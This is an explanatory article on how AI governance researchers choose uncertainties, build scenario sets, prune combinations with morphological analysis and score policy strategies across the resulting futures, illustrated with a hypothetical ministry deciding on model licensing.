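# Generating scenarios and scoring strategies across them in AI governance research

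## Why AI governance uses scenarios, and the basic terms

Scenario planning is a family of methods for choosing a course of action when the future is uncertain. Planners describe several plausible futures, ask how each option would fare in each of them, and choose with all of them in mind. Defence staffs, energy companies and climate scientists have long worked this way. Researchers in AI governance, who study the rules and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, have borrowed the approach because informed people disagree by decades about when AI will match humans at most intellectual work. A policy that would work well if AI reached that level in 2028 may be useless or harmful if it does so in 2060.

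### The basic terms

A ministry might have to settle its AI policy this year without knowing how fast AI will progress. Suppose it is choosing between two drafts. Under the first, developers would immediately need a licence to train any very large model. Under the second, the ministry would pay a small team of inspectors to monitor the technology and ask parliament for the power to introduce licences later. Each draft is a *strategy*, meaning a course of action by a named actor that somebody wants to compare with others.

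The speed of AI progress is a *strategic parameter*, a feature of the world that is uncertain and that changes which strategy is best. The size of next year's wheat harvest is also uncertain, but it isn't a strategic parameter for the ministry because no harvest would change its choice between the drafts. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe), took the term from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas in a 2024 post that argues for scenario planning in AI governance. Its usual examples are the time left before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did; how abruptly capabilities increase around that point; and how hard it is to make such systems safe. Some reports call these parameters "critical uncertainties".

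A *lever* is something the planner can change, such as the licence rule or the inspectors' budget. What counts as a lever depends on who is planning. A ministry in a small country has to take the speed of AI progress as given, but a government that controls exports of the most advanced chips can slow progress abroad, so speed is partly a lever for it. Parameters also differ in how rigid they are. Convergence Analysis points out that the relationship between general intelligence and agency is a fixed fact about the world, whereas the existence of international safety standards depends on what people are now negotiating. Mixing up parameters and levers spoils an exercise in a way that is easy to miss. If the ministry writes "parliament passes a strong licensing law" into one of its futures, it has assumed the decision it wanted to test.

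A *scenario* describes one plausible future. It usually fixes each of a set of uncertainties at a particular value, and it often includes a narrative. The ministry's simplest set has two scenarios, which differ in the speed of AI progress. In the slow one, AI is still a helpful office tool in 2035, while in the fast one, AI systems do most of the work of a software company by 2029. Adding a second parameter with two values, such as whether the leading developers let anyone download their models, would make four scenarios.

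Scenario analysis is worth the effort under *deep uncertainty*, when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. An insurer faces only ordinary uncertainty, because it knows roughly how many houses will burn next year, even though it doesn't know which ones. The ministry's advisers disagree about the chance of fast progress. Even if they settled that, they would still disagree about whether licences would make the world safer if progress is fast, or merely send developers abroad.

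### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

People use "scenario" to mean different things. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) studies stories that news consumers, content creators and developers wrote about generative AI and the news. It uses three categories from earlier work by Börjeson and colleagues. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a given target.

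For the ministry, a projection of current trends to 2029 would be a predictive scenario. The slow and fast pair is exploratory. A normative scenario would start from a 2035 in which powerful AI is under reliable public control and work back to what the ministry must have done by then. Some AI strategists write normative scenarios called theories of victory, which describe a lasting good outcome and a path to it. Kieslich and colleagues judged exploratory scenarios the most suitable for assessing policy, and most scenarios that AI governance researchers produce are exploratory.

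Whether a text is labelled a prediction or an exploratory scenario determines what counts as failure. A prediction fails if events turn out differently, but an exploratory scenario that never comes true may still have been useful if it was plausible and exposed a weakness in a strategy. Authors don't always keep the two separate, sometimes on purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed narrative called *AI 2027* and has since graded it like a forecast. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the narrative's pace.

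### Why a single forecast seemed too little

Scenarios are an alternative to predicting how fast AI will progress and planning for that single prediction. In 2024 Convergence Analysis argued that the track records of AI experts and trained forecasters did not justify relying on their predictions.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would reach two milestones. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" comes when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were 2047 and 2116, although one would expect the dates to be close, since occupations consist of tasks. At least one of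 the medians must therefore be badly off, but we can't tell which from the 69-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, adds that framing moves estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the milestone stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which the milestone would have a given probability, and others for the probability that it would come by a given year. Individual answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes. Grace and colleagues warned readers not to treat even the pooled answers as an accurate guide.

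Forecasters without AI expertise also had a weak record. Metaculus, a website that pools users' predictions, ran a tournament on AI progress in 2019. A later analysis, quoted by Convergence Analysis, found that the pooled forecasts "narrowly" beat chance and did worse than the site's usual forecasts on questions with a numerical answer. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who had examined a different set of AI questions, thought "narrowly" too harsh. On the yes-or-no questions, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The forecasts therefore carried some information, but not much, and Mühlbacher and Scoblic agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most.

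The experts may have lacked training in forecasting, and the forecasters may have lacked knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought the two kinds of expertise together in a long tournament on existential risks, where specialists debated "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The rules rewarded participants for persuading each other. After months of debate and millions of words, the experts still put the risk of extinction from AI much higher than the superforecasters did. This is the most informative of the results because it rules out the explanation that the two groups had not heard each other's arguments.

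Convergence Analysis attributes the difficulty of forecasting AI outcomes to the lack of a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, which is how often an event occurred in those cases. Transformative AI has never arrived before, so there is no base rate for how often humanity comes through it safely.

The 2019 tournament is weak evidence about forecasters today. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a later exercise, the median forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, too low on company revenue and too high on public attention to AI. But short-range skill is little help with the ministry's problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the 2025 results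 did not settle their long-range disagreement.

### How far apart the forecasts stand now

The RAND report's expert-survey figures date from 2023. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the new medians, from 1,580 respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is more recent still and covers a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's view as of November, which is at the early end of the forecasts.

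| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | Portfolio |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
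| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 | Portfolio |

This spread comes partly from differing definitions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI with human-level ability across the board, and Metaculus sets a lower bar for it than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. The superhuman AI researcher is a narrower milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on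 the best human team without AI.

Different definitions don't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The panel's median expert gave a 25 percent chance that a broadly similar milestone would be reached by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier, and news since then may have changed some members' forecasts, but it is unlikely to have changed all of them.

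The estimates are also unstable. The researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from about 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the December 2024 survey. The Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033. People who follow AI closely can still be surprised. In August 2026, under even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models, there was less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from an outside assessment of Anthropic that the speed-up had reached 1.7. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it a 30 percent chance. *Early career researcher responses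 to AI in math* (2026) records that an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, came out in September 2026.

Researchers disagree even about the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, in which 22 percent held that AGI already exists and 4 percent that nobody can ever build it.

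### What scenarios add to forecasts

Convergence Analysis presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but more often a strategy works in some and fails in others. The planner then has to forecast which group of scenarios is more likely, a much better question than "when will AGI arrive?"

Suppose, with invented numbers, that licensing at once leaves the country 2 points worse off than waiting in the slow scenario, because developers leave for no gain in safety, and 6 points better off in the fast scenario. If *p* is the probability of the fast scenario, licensing at once has the higher expected score when 6*p* > 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one quarter. The ministry therefore needs to judge only whether fast progress has more than one chance in four, not whether the right year is 2033 or 2050. If licensing at once scored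 higher in both scenarios, the ministry wouldn't need a forecast of speed at all.

Forecasters can address questions like that. The post *Introducing LEAP*, on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, reports that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days and weeks. A commenter on the post argued that it misreports what the panel's answers meant. Unlike most disputes over timelines, this one is worth resolving, because 23 percent is close to the ministry's threshold.

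Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They want *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of an event if somebody takes a stated action or a stated scenario holds. The ministry would ask how likely a serious accident is if it licenses now, and how likely if it waits. Sarma and colleagues also compare AI with defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is.

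Planners who use scenarios still depend on forecasts, although the forecasts can be less precise. Calling a scenario plausible is itself a rough forecast, and whoever draws up the list can leave out the future that matters. A planner in August 2026 who trusted the AI Futures Project's models and dropped every scenario they gave less than a 5% chance would have dropped the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues saw three months later.

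### The steps of an exercise

In the research agenda for its AI Clarity programme, Convergence Analysis divides the work into exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies across them. In practice, an analyst goes through seven steps.

1. Set the question. The ministry writes down who decides, between which strategies, by what date, and how many years ahead the comparison should look.
2. Choose the parameters. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a catalogue of the underlying drivers as the standard first step in foresight work, and its own project on AI began with 25. The ministry might keep two.
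3. Build the scenarios, by combining parameter values, by writing a story, or by having people play the actors.
4. Choose the criteria for a good or bad result. Many AI strategists use threat models, which describe a catastrophe and the steps that lead directly to it, or theories of victory. Convergence Analysis's agenda puts the search for such hazards ahead of the choice of parameters, so the order is not sacred.
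5. Score each strategy in each scenario. With two drafts and four scenarios the ministry has eight judgements to make, and it should write down a reason for each.
6. Combine the scores into a choice. The ministry may weight the scenarios by probability, as in the sum above, or look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well in a wide range of them.
7. Check the result. The ministry changes a doubtful score, adds a scenario that somebody had dismissed, or hands the same materials to a second team, and sees whether the same draft still wins.

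## Choosing the uncertainties that define the scenarios

The ministry's slow and fast futures differ only in the speed of AI progress. That one parameter may be enough. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of scenarios in which analysts have to score every strategy, so they should have a reason for adding one.

### One parameter

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, varies only the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its four scenarios, progress by 2030 has stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated. Because readers could interpret a label like "progress slows" very differently, the paper scores AI in each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine indicators, including language, problem solving and physical manipulation. A score of 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine,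 and they remain at those scores if progress stalls. If progress accelerates, seven scores reach 5 and the two for robots reach 4. The paper also uses the length of tasks that AI completes more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at double the starting value | 4 hours |
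| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 percent faster | Over a month |

The lowest value, a stall at four hours, was out of date by the time it was published. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites a figure of 12 hours for that same month, at about the same success rate, from the evaluation group METR. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher value.

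A single pace of progress also leaves out the possibility that some abilities improve faster than others. Hobbs and colleagues assume that abilities keep improving at their present relative rates, then relax that assumption in two variants of each scenario. In "Forgetful AI", for example, creativity and vision improve quickly but memory and learning do not. Such variants let an analyst test a second parameter without doubling the size of the set.

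An earlier case is *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), in which the economist Anton Korinek asked policymakers to test their economic policies against three scenarios: AGI in five years, AGI in 20 years and business as usual. He gave each more than a 10 percent chance. The scenarios differ in an assumption about human ability as well as in timing. In the two AGI scenarios, there is a ceiling on how complex a task the human brain can handle, so machines eventually do all work and wages collapse. Under business as usual, there is no ceiling, and displaced workers move on to harder tasks. The ceiling may matter more than the date to a treasury that relies on taxes on wages.

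Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose a different uncertainty, how difficult alignment is (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Convergence Analysis quotes Anthropic's three levels of difficulty. Anthropic works both on making systems safer and on measuring how safe they are. In the optimistic case, the measurements confirm that the systems are safe. In the intermediate case, the two lines of work together may be what averts a catastrophe. In the pessimistic case, the safety techniques fail, and the measurements help convince everyone else of this. Both lines of work are useful at every level, so the difficulty of alignment affects how Anthropic should divide its effort more than whether it should do the work.

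Economic officials may care more about how fast businesses adopt AI than about what it can do, because tax revenue falls when firms replace workers, which can happen years after a laboratory has shown that they could. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report an International Monetary Fund exercise that assumed rapid technical progress and varied only adoption, which was either uneven or "runaway".

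### Two parameters and combination effects

The most familiar format is a two-by-two grid. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses AI advancement with talent development to get four scenarios for 2030. In one of them, "Supercharged Progress", AI makes exponential breakthroughs and most people are ready to work with it. An axis can have more than two values. Convergence Analysis crosses Korinek's three timelines with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty to get nine scenarios.

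The reason to build a grid is that parameters can have *combination effects*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. For example, whether faster progress is worse depends on how hard alignment is. Someone worried about AI risk who considered only timelines would probably prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five. But if alignment is easy, AGI might do more good than harm, and the same person might want it sooner. If alignment is hard, the extra 15 years give researchers more time to solve it.

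Combination effects can change a decision. Suppose the ministry adds alignment difficulty as a parameter alongside speed and scores how much better immediate licensing does than waiting. The numbers are again invented.

| | Alignment easy | Alignment hard |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | −3 | −1 |
| Fast progress | −2 | +14 |

If alignment is easy, developers would have built safe systems anyway, and the licence only drives some developers abroad. If alignment is hard but AI progress is slow, the ministry can introduce licences later. Licensing immediately is worthwhile only if dangerous systems are hard to control and will arrive soon.

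If alignment has a 50 percent chance of being hard, the rows average −2 and +6, the figures the ministry started with, and licensing at once is the better choice when the chance of fast progress is above 25 percent. If the chance of hard alignment is instead 20 percent, whatever the speed of progress, the rows average −2.6 and +1.2, and the threshold rises to 68 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance, which is close to the first threshold but far below the second.

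Hua and Belfield faced the extra work that larger grids require when they studied whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. According to Convergence Analysis, they chose five variables. Four had three values each: which input matters most (algorithms, computing power or data), how fast AI develops, what it can do, and how many developers have comparable systems. The fifth, with six values, described whether those developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. They assessed the variables one at a time instead, which requires only 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 18 assessments.

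The shortcut misses the effects of combining variables, except within the fifth variable, which already combines two parameters. A competition case that lasts several years might restrain a lone dominant developer if progress is slow but come too late if it is fast. Judging the strategy separately under "one developer" and "fast progress" would miss this. The shortcut would mislead the ministry in the same way, because licensing at once looks good on average when progress is fast (+6) and when alignment is hard (+6.5), yet it loses in three of the four cells.

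Assessing uncertainties one at a time is safe only if their effects are additive, meaning that the advantage of one strategy over another can be written as *f*(speed) + *g*(alignment). The effects in the ministry's table are not additive, because going from slow to fast adds 1 point to that advantage when alignment is easy and 15 when it is hard. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through whole combinations by hand at around four to six parameters, depending on how many values each has.

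### Expert disagreements as a source of parameters

If only a handful of parameters will fit, disputes among experts are a natural place to look for good candidates. Sarma and colleagues trace the differences between AGI forecasts to three disagreements, and for each they set out the rival positions and the evidence that might show which is right.

| Disagreement | Rival positions | What could settle it |
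|---|---|---|
| Capability | Larger versions of today's systems will reach AGI, or they will hit limits that only new methods can overcome | Whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem |
| Diffusion | AGI would spread through the economy quickly, or regulation, liability and physical infrastructure would hold it back | Possibly nothing short of watching far more capable systems meet those barriers |
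| Takeoff | After human level, capabilities rise gradually, rise rapidly or meet lasting bottlenecks | The share of AI research that AI systems carry out |

An analyst can turn each row into a parameter, with the rival positions as its values. The rows for takeoff and diffusion are easy to confuse. Takeoff concerns how fast capabilities improve, and diffusion concerns how fast existing capabilities change the economy. If takeoff is rapid and diffusion is slow, AI could become far more powerful inside a few companies while outsiders notice little, and inspectors who judge progress by the products on sale would miss it. The economy could also change completely without any sudden jump in capability, if takeoff is gradual and diffusion is rapid.

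Sarma and colleagues also link combinations of positions to policies. If scaling is enough and takeoff is fast, they recommend urgent investment in safety. If deep learning, the method behind today's systems, meets fundamental limits, they recommend governing narrow uses of AI and avoiding overpreparation. But the list is meant to explain why experts disagree about AGI, and it does not cover who controls the technology or whether governments cooperate. A planner who took parameters only from this list would miss both.

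### From 25 candidates to nine

The Centre for Future Generations started from a much longer list of factors and applied two tests. The first was decision relevance. A factor passed if a change in it would alter a major choice, such as where billions in AI investment go, what an international agreement covers or what safety researchers work on. Twenty-five factors passed, but only nine of them also passed the second test, causal independence. The team rejected a factor as "upstream" if it mattered mainly through its influence on other factors, and as "downstream" if it mostly followed from them.

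A public backlash, for example, was excluded as upstream because it would matter by making a safety agreement more likely and perhaps stopping companies from building larger models. Mass unemployment was excluded as downstream because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. The published tables cover 22 of the 25 factors: nine that were kept, ten excluded as upstream and three excluded as downstream. The upstream factors include the 2024 US presidential election, which took place while the project was under way.

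The team gave each surviving parameter two values, yes and no, and a definition that says what counts as yes.

| Parameter | Counts as "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI could make the whole research process at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent misuse on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage |
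| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched projects of over $10 billion to win the race |
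| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict the most advanced models |

Most of these definitions are concrete enough for someone to check in 2030 whether the event happened, but this also makes them coarse. For example, the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project reported in November 2026 is below the threshold for automated research, so it would count as "no", the same as no speed-up at all.

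Causal independence is a judgement, and some of the team's rejections are debatable. The team rejected a sudden takeoff, from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, as upstream because it mostly makes misaligned AI more likely. But takeoff speed also determines how long a government has to react. The ministry's second draft depends on asking parliament for powers later, so the ministry should restore takeoff speed as an uncertainty.

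Readers may not need all nine variables. *Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025) describes the centre's finished set of five scenarios with just two, the pace of progress and whether few or many actors control development.

### Six uncertainties on a five-point scale

The Government Office for Science uses six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each has a scale from 1 to 5, with a description of both ends. For adoption, 1 means that people and businesses use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with tight limits on its autonomy, while 5 means that AI is used throughout the economy and acts with considerable autonomy.

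The ends of each scale mark the plausible range for 2030, not the limits of what is conceivable. A 1 on capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and a 5 on security still leaves some malicious use. This guards against the problem with the OECD's lowest value, which was too close to the present.

The office gives labour displacement, which the Centre for Future Generations rejected, a separate scale from adoption so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what happens to their jobs. Its scenarios "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" both score 3 on capability, and they score 4 and 5 on adoption. Displacement is 2 in "Augmented Growth", where unemployment stays stable, and 4 in "Transformation Economy", where unemployment reaches the level of a recession. The economic research that Barhoumi and colleagues summarise supports the separation. Automating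 the expert part of a job, as satellite navigation did for taxi drivers, lets more people do the job and can hold down wages. Automating the routine part, as proofreading software does, raises the pay of the workers who remain but reduces their number. This gives a labour ministry good reason to keep displacement as a parameter.

The office leaves any intervention by the UK government out of its scenarios, so that officials can test policies against them.

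### Errors in the choice of parameters

Levers can still end up in scenarios. In "Augmented Growth", allies including the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on shared safety standards. A British official who wanted to test whether to join such standards would find the decision already made. The World Economic Forum's talent axis has a similar problem, since governments and employers pay for much of the training that would move a country along it. Limiting the scenario to what others do fixes this. The scenario could say that Britain's allies are ready to sign, leaving Britain's own choice to the strategies.

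Vague end points are harder to spot, because a scale can look precise when it isn't. The low end of the Government Office for Science's distribution scale combines a few dominant developers, weak open models and high costs. The scenario "Transformation Economy" scores 1 on this scale because two American companies dominate, even though AI is affordable for most uses. A competition authority and a hospital buying software would want different scores for that scenario. Even a numerical definition can be inconsistent. The Centre for Future Generations defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but describes the same parameter as a lead of at least a year when it explains which combinations it discarded. Having two colleagues separately score the same short story can catch such faults. If one gives it a 2 and the other a 4, the scale's description needs rewriting.

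Two parameters may also measure the same thing, which produces impossible scenarios and counts one consideration twice. To check, the analyst can try to describe a believable world in which the first is high and the second low, and then the reverse. Adoption and displacement pass this test, since "Augmented Growth" has high adoption and little displacement, and a few firms could cut many jobs while most of the economy hardly used AI. Capability and adoption are more doubtful. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better AI leads to wider use, but concedes that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this. The centre's "clear front-runner" and "narrow US lead" overlap, because an American company a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China, so the US lead cannot be narrow. A single parameter for who leads, with the values "an American developer by a year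 or more", "a Chinese developer by a year or more" and "nobody", would remove that contradiction.

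## Cutting many combinations to a few consistent scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) settled on nine yes-or-no parameters, which make 2⁹ = 512 combinations. That is too many to write a story for each one or score a policy in all of them. Some combinations contradict themselves, and many others differ only in details that wouldn't change a decision, so an analyst can get down to a handful of scenarios by deleting the contradictory ones and merging the similar ones.

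### Morphological analysis

The usual method is *morphological analysis*, which lists all combinations of parameter values and removes those that contain incompatible pairs. Fritz Zwicky devised it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) lists uses since then, ranging from engineering design to policy analysis. CFG chose the method partly because Norway had used it to plan security policy.

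The analyst first lists the possible values of each parameter in a column. A combination takes one value from every column. The analyst then judges whether each pair of values from different columns could hold in the same world. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations but only 36 pairs of parameters, each with four pairs of values (yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no). The analyst therefore makes 36 × 4 = 144 judgements instead of 512, and each is much easier because it concerns two facts rather than nine.

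Researchers then remove every combination that contains a forbidden pair. CFG judged that the US and China would not be in an escalating AI race unless AI could automate AI research, because without the resulting gains AI would probably not become a high enough priority for national security. This forbids "escalating rivalry: yes" together with "automated research: no". The other seven parameters can take any values, so the rule removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. Four such rules with no parameter in common would leave 3⁴ × 2 = 162 combinations. The typical reduction is larger, at 90 or even 99 percent, according to Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022).

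Judging pairs saves work only if there are enough parameters. With *n* yes-or-no parameters, there are 2*n*(*n* − 1) pairs of values and 2ⁿ combinations. Five parameters give 40 pairs and 32 combinations, so reading through the combinations is quicker. Six give 60 pairs and 64 combinations, and 14 give 364 pairs and 16,384 combinations. Even with five parameters, though, the pair judgements record why each combination was excluded, and a colleague can dispute them one at a time.

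Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for forbidding a pair of values. The two may contradict each other logically, they may be very improbable together in practice, or the analyst may rule them out on normative grounds, which Ritchey allows only with care and a clear label. CFG's rule about rivalry rests on practical improbability, and it can be challenged. Both governments might launch the $10 billion projects that count as escalation before either has automated research, because they expect it to arrive. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared a German atomic bomb, at a time when nobody had one. An analyst who accepts this objection would restore the 128 combinations, including some in which a race starts early enough for diplomats to stop it.

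Judging the pairs also tests the definitions. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes this use alongside reducing the number of combinations. If two analysts disagree about whether a dominant developer can coexist with powerful open-weight models, they may mean different things by "dominant", and they should settle that before deleting anything.

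### From the survivors to a short list

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) followed the whole procedure in 2023 to develop *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the predecessor of its current scenarios. It clustered 27 narrow uncertainties into five broad ones, close to the six it uses now. For each of the five, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. It tested each outcome against every other and eliminated combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted on these, and the five they chose became the published scenarios. More than 70 experts took part in the workshops and reviews.

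GO-Science called its two-valued axes an "unrealistically binary simplification", but used them to sort the combinations and restored the detail when it wrote the narratives. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", for instance, technology firms control capable but narrow systems, businesses profit from automation and the public turns against it. GO-Science also had to work out how the world could get from the present to each end state by 2030. This gave it another check on whether the combination made sense.

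The elimination removed 19 combinations because they were hard to believe. The vote removed eight that had passed this test, because the other five were diverse and interesting enough as a set. A strategy that would fail badly in one of those eight has a weakness that a planner who uses only the published five may never find. With little extra work, the planner can keep the eight on file and test the winning strategy against them at the end.

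The office says it used the same method for its June 2026 scenarios, but it gives no new counts. Six scales with five points each would allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The five published scenarios use only three levels of technical progress. Progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one.

CFG relied on grouping more than on votes. After the deletions, the team started from a situation it thought the set had to include, such as competition between the US and China turning into conflict. It fixed the values that define this situation: AI has automated AI research, the American lead is small and there is no treaty. Then it varied the remaining parameters and asked whether each change, such as the presence of open-weight models, would alter what the scenario meant for policymakers. Variants that would not alter this did not become separate scenarios. This produced ten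 archetypes, roughly the number CFG had expected readers to be able to handle.

Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government then reviewed the drafts. CFG deliberately left out people with direct ties to industry. The review changed the content as well as the wording. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers suggested a long standoff between rival blocs, in which states act with more restraint, so CFG wrote both versions.

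The finished set, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five core scenarios with two endings each. The two endings of "Plateau" share one story until mid-2027, when the leading company completes an enormous training run. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and investors lose interest. In the other, the run succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. Branching like this keeps ten futures manageable, and readers can see which event to watch for.

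### Deleting a future because it is "irrelevant"

CFG discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Inconsistent or implausible combinations probably won't happen, but an irrelevant one might, and it is dropped only because the analyst decided that readers don't need it. For example, CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered misuse more important for policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. It said it left them out "not because it is unlikely".

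That choice is sensible for an agency that defends against cyberattacks, but it would badly mislead a government deciding whether to ban open-weight models. After this deletion, every remaining combination with open-weight models also includes the harm that a ban is meant to prevent, and none shows a ban that gives up the benefits of these models without preventing any harm.

GO-Science's earlier set has a similar gap, because the office deliberately avoided largely benign futures. It wanted to test policies against difficult conditions, and most of the experts it consulted thought that a good outcome would require government action. Leaving out benign futures can change how policies compare. In the ministry's choice between licensing at once and waiting, licensing was better if the chance of fast progress was above 25 percent, assuming alignment was as likely to be hard as easy. Suppose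 an analyst drops both easy-alignment futures as too benign. Licensing at once then scores 1 point less than waiting if progress is slow and 14 points more if it is fast, so the threshold falls to one in fifteen, or about 7 percent, and licensing looks much better without any new argument for it.

The 2026 scenarios partly correct this. The office added "Augmented Growth", in which the economy booms, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

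Sometimes the analyst should merge combinations instead of deleting them. CFG reasoned that if AI cannot automate AI research, it is less likely to become highly capable, so it matters less whether anyone knows how to align it. CFG therefore discarded the combination of "no automated research" and "no scalable alignment". Taken literally, this leaves only slow futures in which somebody has solved alignment, but CFG's reasoning supports a single slow scenario that leaves the state of alignment open.

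An analyst can catch such accidents by counting the combinations left after each deletion. If both this rule and the one about rivalry apply, 320 of the 512 combinations remain, and AI has automated AI research in 256 of them. The share with automated research has risen from 50 to 80 percent purely because of which pairs the analyst struck out, so the rise is not evidence of how likely automated research is.

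### Conflicts among three values

Checking only pairs of parameter values for conflicts can miss three values that are impossible together. Suppose the parameters include whether companies keep training ever larger models, whether AI earns much revenue, and whether investors and governments still provide money. Companies can train larger models with little revenue if investors or governments fund them, or without outside funding if customers pay enough. They can also have little revenue and no outside funding if they stop training larger models. But they can't keep training larger models for long with little revenue and no outside funding.

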